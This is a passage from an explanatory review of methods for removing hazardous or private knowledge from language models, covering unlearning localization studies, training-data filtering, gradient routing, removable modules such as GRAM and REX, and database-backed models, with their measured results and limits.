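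A method can remove information without being precise. In the larger model, MemFlex removed the email addresses as thoroughly as OracleGrad did. MemFlex left the answers in the retain set as the model's first choice, but reduced their probability from near certainty to almost zero. With OracleGrad, that probability stayed at 99.9%.

To see whether the details would come back, Boglioni and colleagues trained the unlearned models to answer questions about other invented people. They then prompted the models 200 times and counted how many of the 100 people in the forget set were people whose details leaked at least once. Models unlearned with AlphaEdit and MemFlex leaked many people's email addresses, those unlearned with SimNPO leaked fewer, and those unlearned with OracleGrad leaked the fewest.

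For phone and license numbers, however, SimNPO resisted this attack as well as OracleGrad did. A model may be able to guess an email address from a person's name, but it can hardly guess a license number. OracleGrad's advantage therefore disappeared on the details where a leak is the best evidence of stored knowledge.

Boglioni and colleagues also did not run OracleGrad on an equal number of random weights, the control that Lee and colleagues used. The other methods differ from OracleGrad in more than which weights they change, so its success could come partly from its training objective, or from changing only 15% of the weights, regardless of which ones.

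### Later comparisons with random weights

Qian, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Storage Is Not Strategy*, added a random control to the LACUNA test. They compared ten ways of choosing which weights of the larger model to change, scoring each by how much the model forgot minus the damage to other abilities. One way of choosing, which they credit partly to Guo and colleagues, ranked first with NPO and eighth with SimNPO. The best weights to change therefore depend on the unlearning method, even for two closely related methods.

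Choosing weights at random came ninth with NPO and last with SimNPO. On questions derived from TOFU, it came third out of ten with both. The difference would make sense if targeting helps mainly when training has confined the facts to certain weights, as in LACUNA.

Qian and colleagues also taught a model invented facts by changing either its own weights or a small add-on called a LoRA. Their localization method identified where each fact was stored almost perfectly, scoring 0.981 on LACUNA's precision scale. But unlearning worked better in the add-on for 35 of 36 facts, regardless of where the fact was stored. Unlearning at the true location worked better for only 17 of the 36, about what would be expected by chance.

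Training can also change which parts of a model matter for a task. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating by Old Maps*, found that attention components shifted much more than feed-forward ones. A map of the components that matter, made before unlearning, may therefore be out of date before unlearning ends. In arithmetic, training only the mapped components had no substantial advantage over training random ones.

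They also tried to remove hazardous biology, which is closer to what a developer would want to remove. The model then answered 26.4% of WMDP's biology questions correctly when unlearning had changed only the mapped components, 28.4% when it had changed random ones, and 31.5% when it could change all of them. Guessing gives 25%. Changing the mapped components also preserved other knowledge slightly better than changing random ones (45.7% against 44.1%). The researchers think localization looks effective mainly because people test it on factual knowledge, which depends heavily on the more stable feed-forward layers. This could explain why Guo and colleagues got good results with facts about athletes' sports.

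The newest comparison, *Selective Capability Removal in Open-Weight Models* (Proud and Fram, 2026), is no more encouraging. In it, four localization methods either failed to beat untargeted changes or gave inconclusive results when compared with random locations.

### Why the three main studies disagree

Each of the three main studies left out a different part of the ideal experiment.

| Study | Knew the true location | Compared it with random weights | Tried to bring the knowledge back |
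|---|---|---|---|
| Guo and colleagues | No | Random weights tested, but not against a known location | Yes |
| Lee and colleagues | Yes | Yes | No |
| Boglioni and colleagues | Yes | No | Yes |

Lee and colleagues' results and LACUNA's can both be right. Changing almost any large set of weights may be enough to stop a model from giving an answer, while changing the weights that hold the answer makes it harder to bring back. Units A and B in the example above behave this way. A test would apply the same unlearning method to two copies of a model, changing the right weights in one and an equal number of wrong weights in the other, then retrain both and compare how much of the removed knowledge returns.

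Even if targeting the right weights improves removal, a developer with a finished model would have to find them, and the existing methods tested in LACUNA did barely better than chance at this. That test may be unusually hard, because it scatters each group's details over individual weights with no pattern. In an ordinary model, the knowledge might be grouped by neuron or layer, which would make it easier to find.

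Boglioni and colleagues acknowledge that an ordinary model, whose weights all learn from every text, may not store memories locally. Lee and colleagues don't know whether their result applies to knowledge learned that way. Hochman and colleagues found that most facts can reach the answer by a second path, which also suggests that knowledge may not be stored in one place. Boglioni and colleagues suggest confining sensitive data to chosen weights during training instead. Shilov and colleagues found that knowledge removed after such training takes far longer to relearn than knowledge that RMU has suppressed.

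### Invented people and real sciences

An invented person's license number should be easier to remove than a fact about viruses. None of the model's other knowledge depends on the number, and the model could not infer it from related facts, the way it might infer how measles spreads.

LACUNA also makes the forget and retain sets more distinct than a developer could. If the forget set contains email addresses, the retain set contains another kind of detail, such as license numbers. Boglioni and colleagues chose this arrangement because some methods did poorly when both sets contained the same kind of detail. AlphaEdit, for example, could not forget some details without losing similar ones. A developer trying to remove knowledge of virology would often find the same proteins and laboratory methods in both the texts to forget and the texts to keep.

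A science might still be easier to locate in a model than a list of personal details. Its facts share a vocabulary and appear together in many texts, so a model could learn to use some of the same neurons for all of them. But the model would probably also use those neurons for knowledge that vaccine researchers need.

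## Training a model so that knowledge can be cut out

Unlearning starts from a trained model, in which hazardous and harmless text have already changed many of the same weights. Developers can avoid much of this problem by leaving hazardous text out of the training data or by controlling which weights that text changes during training.

### Leaving the hazardous text out

O'Brien and colleagues trained several models with 6.9 billion weights on 550 billion tokens each. They trained one model on all the data and the others on data without the documents that a filter had flagged as hazardous biology. Filtering took less than 1% as much computing as training.

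The researchers then tried to teach the filtered models the missing material, using up to 305 million tokens of scientific text on hazardous biology over 10,000 training steps. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this training as models protected by the best methods applied after training. One of those methods, circuit breaking, trains a finished model to scramble its internal activity when it reads hazardous text. This protection quickly failed even when the extra training used only Wikipedia articles. The same articles did not improve the filtered models' knowledge of hazardous biology.

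O'Brien and colleagues concede that 10,000 training steps is not many, because anyone who can run 100 can probably run thousands more. They expect attackers to have more trouble finding good text than computing power. If so, filtering protects rare laboratory knowledge better than it protects anything in a published textbook.

Filtering also can't stop a model from using hazardous text in its prompt. Circuit breaking helped with this, so the two methods complement each other, but no combination withstood both extra training and hazardous text in the prompt at the same time. Teaching the models false biology didn't help either, and often raised their scores on hazardous questions, perhaps because the false documents still taught them enough about the subject to guess well.

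Filtering training data by document means either discarding a whole article because of one dangerous paragraph or keeping that paragraph. Rathi and Radford (*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, 2026) filtered individual tokens instead. They tried to remove medical knowledge, a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge, while keeping knowledge of biology. They either hid the medical tokens from the model or left them in the text but didn't train the model to predict them. For the same loss of medical knowledge, filtering tokens preserved more knowledge of biology than filtering documents.

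Filtering also had a larger effect as the models grew from 61 million to 1.8 billion weights. With token filtering, the largest model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computation. With document filtering, it did only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/30 of the computation.

A gap like this can still close quickly. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) removed the most medical fifth of their training text, then trained the filtered models on papers from PubMed, a medical archive. After its initial training on about 20 billion tokens, a filtered model with a billion weights needed only 100,000 more to predict PubMed text as well as the unfiltered model did. This test may make filtering look weaker than it is. The unfiltered model had learned its medicine from web pages, so the filtered model could catch up partly by learning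 how medical papers are written. Glarou and Jaggi also chose the training settings that restored the knowledge fastest, as a competent attacker would.

Recovery became harder when training included one step of gradient ascent on the removed medical text after every 50 ordinary steps. The largest model then needed 2.09 million PubMed tokens to catch up, about 20 times as many as without those steps. For the smallest model, with 113 million weights, the number only tripled. But even 2.09 million tokens is about 0.01% of what the largest model had trained on.

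Filtering is the usual safeguard for models of biological sequences too. According to *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026), the training data for Evo 2 left out the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, which include animals and plants. The data for ESM3-open, a protein model, left out many viral proteins.

A model trained on filtered data is the same for every user, so a developer who wants vaccine researchers to have a model with virology knowledge has to train a second one. The first model also learns from any hazardous text that the filter misses. Gradient routing is an attempt to solve both problems.

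### Choosing which weights a text can change

Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, let the model train on everything but controlled where it learned each thing. In its simplest form, the method multiplies each weight's update by a number *m* that depends on the text:

*w* ← *w* − η · *m* · ∂*L*/∂*w*

With *m* = 1 the weight learns as usual, and with *m* = 0 it learns nothing from that text.

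In one experiment, researchers chose a single number in a model's internal activity. Wherever the next word was "California", they let the model's middle layers learn only through that number. After training, the number was also closely linked to "Oregon", "Sacramento" and "Los", although the researchers had not restricted learning for those words. Raising the number made the model write about California.

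Cloud and colleagues call this spreading "absorption" and suggest that it happens in three steps. First, training on labelled text creates units in the chosen place that are useful for the whole subject. These units then also respond to unlabelled text on the subject and help predict it. That leaves little error for the other weights to correct, so they learn little about the subject.

A toy model shows the effect of the last step. Suppose that predicting text about viruses takes a total support of 1, which can come from an assigned weight *a* or a shared weight *s*. Both start at zero. Labelled text can change only *a*, while unlabelled text changes both by the same amount. If a share *p* of the virus text has labels, *s* gets only 1 − *p* of the updates that *a* gets. Learning stops when *a* + *s* = 1, which gives

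*s* = (1 − *p*) / (2 − *p*)

With 90% of the text labelled, the shared weight *s* ends at 0.09, so deleting the assigned weight *a* removes 91% of the support. If a filter removed the same 90% instead, the model would have only *s*, and the text the filter missed, if there was enough of it, would train *s* to 1. In a real model, the shared weights far outnumber the assigned ones, so absorption also requires the assigned units to respond to the subject more strongly than the shared units do.

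Cloud and colleagues compared the two methods on children's stories, using a small model with 28 million weights. They tried to remove the model's ability to predict stories that mention forests or trees. When some of these stories had no label, routing removed more of this ability than filtering did. When all of them had labels, the ability was harder to restore by retraining after filtering than after routing. Routing also made the model worse at predicting other stories, and the damage grew with the amount of text routed.

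They also tried to remove knowledge of virology from a model with 0.7 billion weights. They routed just 20 tokens, including "virus", "influenza" and "vaccine", to 80 units in each of the first eight layers. Deleting those units damaged predictions of ordinary web text even more than predictions of hazardous biology. The researchers then trained the model briefly on web text to repair it, and on two hazardous documents to see whether the knowledge would return. Its perplexity ended about 20% above the original level on hazardous biology and 3% above it on web text. The removal was therefore selective only after the repair, and training on two documents is a very weak test of whether the knowledge can be recovered.

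### Removing biology from a Wikipedia model

Shilov and colleagues developed a version that does less damage, called selective gradient masking. The earlier method blocked the error signal on its way back through the network, which also changed what other weights learned. It also left many weights open to hazardous text. The new version calculates all the gradients normally and only then sets some of them to zero. The rules depend on the label:

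1. Text labelled as biology passes through the whole model but changes only the assigned weights.
2. Text that is clearly about something else passes through the model with the assigned weights set to zero. The model therefore learns to handle other subjects without them.
3. All remaining text, including any biology that the labels missed, passes through the whole model and can change every weight.

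After training, the developer sets the assigned weights to zero permanently.

Absorption can happen under the third rule, and Shilov and colleagues measured it in a model that learned English and Spanish. They assigned weights to Spanish but left a fifth of the Spanish text, 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After they deleted the assigned weights, the model was about as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 tokens of it, so less than 1% of the unlabelled Spanish had leaked into the other weights. Leakage fell as model size increased from 8 million to 64 million weights.

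To see why so little Spanish leaked, they checked how strongly each language would change each group of weights without masks. Spanish text changed the assigned weights far more than English text did. English text changed the other weights more than Spanish text did, but by a much smaller margin, so the size of the changes does not fully explain why so little leaked.

In a more realistic test, the researchers trained a model with 254 million weights on the English Wikipedia. An automatic classifier had labelled each article by topic, and biology made up 3.7% of the text. The researchers assigned biology one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 feed-forward units in each layer. They compared the result with a weak filter, which removed the biology articles, and a strict one, which also removed medicine, chemistry and the environment.

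The table gives the losses as a compute penalty. A penalty of 38% means the model predicts a subject only as well as an ordinary model does after 62% of its training.

| | Weak filter | Strict filter | Gradient masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty on biology | 95% | 96% | 99% |
| Penalty on medicine, chemistry and environment | 7% | 67% | 38% |
| Penalty on other subjects | −10% | −15% | About 6% |
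| Biology tokens needed to relearn | 85 million | 92 million | 92 million |

The filtered models did better than the ordinary one on other subjects because the training time freed by filtering went to those subjects. Masking removed slightly more biology than either filter and did less harm to neighbouring subjects than the strict filter. But masking's 38% penalty on these neighbouring subjects is still large enough that a hospital using the model would notice it.

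After RMU, a model needed only 13 million biology tokens to relearn biology, about a seventh as many as after masking. The masked model needed about two-thirds as many as the roughly 137 million in the whole training set. However, it may have resisted relearning partly because it was a slightly worse model overall. When Shilov and colleagues compared it with filtered models that were equally good at general subjects, it took about as long to relearn biology as the model with the weak filter. It also relearned faster at first, which suggests that some of the removal was shallow.

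The same training run was also supposed to provide a second model for trusted users, with the assigned weights intact. But even with those weights, the model had a penalty of 85% on biology, so it would have been of little use to a biologist. A looser version, which let biology text change more of the weights, had a penalty of 30% before deletion and 88% after, the latter somewhat lower than the penalty with filtering. Developers therefore have to trade off how well the trusted users' model knows the subject against how thoroughly they can remove it.

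All of these results measure how well small models predict text. The models were too weak for WMDP's questions to be a useful test, and real hazardous text is probably much rarer than biology is on Wikipedia.

### Several removable modules in one model

Roland and colleagues extended the idea to several subjects at once. Their method, gradient-routed auxiliary modules or GRAM, adds small modules to every feed-forward layer, one for each removable subject. The layer's output is

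output = *E*₀(*x*) + *m*₁*E*₁(*x*) + *m*₂*E*₂(*x*) + *m*₃*E*₃(*x*) + *m*₄*E*₄(*x*)

where *E*₀ is the core, which is always on, and the other four are the modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp, a rare programming language. Each *m* is a switch, set to 1 or 0. Unlike a mixture-of-experts model, GRAM has no router that learns where to send each token. The labels on the training text decide which modules are on.

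In the main experiment, the model had 800 million weights, and each module was a tenth as wide as the core. Virology texts passed through both the core and the virology module, but they changed the core only half the time, while always changing the module. Never letting them change the core would have separated the subjects better, but the model would have learned less virology. For one in five batches of ordinary text, the researchers also switched on a random module so that the core would work with or without the modules.

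They measured the results with a compute ratio, which is one minus the penalty used for the Wikipedia model:

compute ratio = training steps an ordinary model needs to reach the same loss / steps in its full training

If a model without its virology module predicts virology as well as an ordinary model did after 3,000 of 10,000 training steps, its ratio is 0.3. A perfect method would have a ratio of at least 1 on every subject it keeps and 0 on every subject it removes. In the experiment with children's stories, GRAM's ratio was 0.94 on the core stories and 0.95 on the topics it kept, while separately filtered models had a ratio of 0.96 on both.

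GRAM's main advantage over filtering is that a single training run gives 16 possible versions of the model, one for each combination of its four switches, while filtering needs a new run for each version. The switches also work well together. The model was as good at virology with all four modules on as with only the virology module on, although it had never trained with all of them on.

Roland and colleagues also tested a simpler method. They trained a model without any of the four subjects and then taught it each one through a separate LoRA, the kind of small add-on that Qian and colleagues used. Using one add-on at a time worked about as well as GRAM, but the model generally got worse when several were on together. The add-ons also depended more on good labels. When only half the training text had labels, the average compute ratio on removed subjects was 0.60 for GRAM and 0.85 for both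 the add-ons and filtering. GRAM removed more knowledge, probably because of absorption, but a model with a ratio of 0.60 still retains a lot of that knowledge.

Roland and colleagues then trained models with between 50 million and 5 billion weights. The larger the model, the less it knew about the removed subjects compared with an ordinary model of the same size, while its core abilities stayed close to normal. Filtering showed the same trend. The researchers suggest that small models mostly learn general features of language that they can pick up from any text, while larger models learn more facts that appear only in text on the subject, and so lose more when they can't use that text.

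The larger models also regained less of the removed knowledge when the researchers retrained them on half a million tokens. Part of this trend comes from the test, which used the same amount of retraining for every model even though the larger ones had originally trained on far more text. The researchers expect longer retraining to bring back some of the knowledge, as it can in models trained on filtered data. They also trained only one model at each of the two largest sizes, and the 5-billion-weight model gave an odd result for virology, which they blame on its settings. They don't know whether the separation survives the later training that turns a model into an assistant.

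### Moving knowledge inside a finished model

Masking and GRAM both require training a model from scratch. Jin and colleagues designed REX, short for "relocating into removable experts", for mixture-of-experts models that have already finished their main training. It has four steps:

1. Find the experts that hazardous text uses more than general text does. For each expert, subtract the share of general tokens that the router sends to it from the share of hazardous tokens. In every layer, copy the eight experts with the largest difference.
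2. Weaken the originals of those eight experts, for example by halving their strength.
3. Train the model on both kinds of text. Hazardous text can change only the copies, and general text can change only the original experts, with the copies switched off. Both can change the router, and extra penalties push it to send hazardous text to the copies and general text elsewhere.
4. Delete the copies, then use a light form of RMU on the remaining experts.

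The second step is a compromise between leaving the original experts at full strength and setting them to zero. Jin and colleagues argue that at full strength the originals would compete with the copies for hazardous text, and that setting them to zero would severely damage the model's general abilities. If they are right about the damage, even the experts most closely tied to hazardous biology also matter for other subjects.

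The researchers tested REX on three models. The fall of 48.4 percentage points mentioned earlier came from Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, which has 35 billion weights. The finished version answered 80.8% of WMDP's biology questions correctly with the copies in place and 32.4% without them. Its MMLU score fell by 2.9 points.

The 48.4-point figure overstates how much knowledge was only in the copies. Before the RMU step, deleting the copies lowered the score by only 18.9 points, from 81.8% to 62.9%. Some of the knowledge remained in the other experts and in parts that REX doesn't change when it moves knowledge, such as attention. RMU then suppressed much of what was left. Applying the same RMU step to the original model, without moving anything, lowered its score to 41.6%.

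Moving the knowledge did have an effect, however. In another model, Intern-S2, deleting the copies before the RMU step lowered the biology score from 79.4% to 64.3%, while deleting the same number of other experts at random lowered it only to 78.9%.

REX's clearest advantage appeared after further training. The researchers trained each version of Qwen3.5 on 250 million tokens of ordinary instructions and answers that excluded the life sciences. The table shows the share of WMDP's biology questions that each version answered correctly.

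| Version of Qwen3.5 | Before further training | After further training |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 83.2% | 84.0% |
| RMU, the best rival before further training | 44.1% | 78.3% |
| REX, copies deleted before further training | 32.4% | 63.0% |
| REX, copies deleted after further training | 32.4% | 42.8% |

The 42.8% comes from a model that kept its copies during the further training, and the copies were deleted only at the end. Until then, the router kept sending them text related to biology, so much of what the model relearned was stored in the copies and deleted with them. A developer can do the further training first and then delete the copies before releasing a model. Someone who downloads the released model doesn't have the copies, so the 63.0% is a better guide to what they could recover.

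That score is almost the same as the 62.9% from before the RMU step. In Intern-S2 the two scores were also almost equal, at 64.6% and 64.3%. Ordinary further training seems to have undone most of what RMU had added in these two models. The third model, Gemma 4, recovered less of its score, which was 70.2% before the RMU step and 55.7% after the further training. None of this training was meant to restore the knowledge. An attacker would train the model on text about hazardous biology, which Jin and colleagues did not test.

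REX also removed knowledge that isn't hazardous. The final model scored 5.2 points lower on MMLU than the original Qwen3.5. The 2.9-point figure leaves out the points lost earlier, while the knowledge was being moved and cleaned up. Across the three models, ten biology and health subjects accounted for 57% to 75% of the drop, although they make up only 15% of the questions. On these subjects, Intern-S2 scored 68.2% after REX and 85.8% after RMU alone, so REX's longer-lasting removal also takes away more of the biology and medicine that people want to keep.

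### Keeping facts outside the weights

*Pre-training Limited Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge* (2025) describes models that learn to look facts up in a database as they write, so they don't have to store every fact in their weights. A developer can remove a fact by deleting its database entry, without changing the weights. In a test on TOFU's invented authors, deleting entries made the model forget the chosen authors without making it less useful, whereas unlearning with NPO caused some loss of usefulness.

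*Co-LMLM* (2026) reports a similar result for a newer design. After the deletion, a statistical test could not distinguish the model's answers about the forgotten authors from the answers of a model that had never learned about those authors.

Raeesi and Roed (2026), in *Auditing Forgetting in Limited Memory Language Models*, checked where deleted facts might survive. They tested the same model with the full database, with some entries deleted, and with lookups switched off. With lookups off, the model almost never gave a deleted answer, so its weights held hardly any of those facts. With lookups on, between 0.7% and 13.6% of the deleted facts survived, depending on the database. Other entries can supply a deleted answer, as when the entry for an author's birthplace is deleted but an entry for the author's home town names the same place.

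This works best for facts that fit in a database entry, such as a date or a place. The skill of working out why an experiment failed and a general understanding of how viruses spread don't fit in one. Anyone who has the deleted entries can also put them back or paste them into a prompt. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a company that runs its own model could make use of this by filtering hazardous biology out of the training data and giving only trusted users access to a database that contains it.
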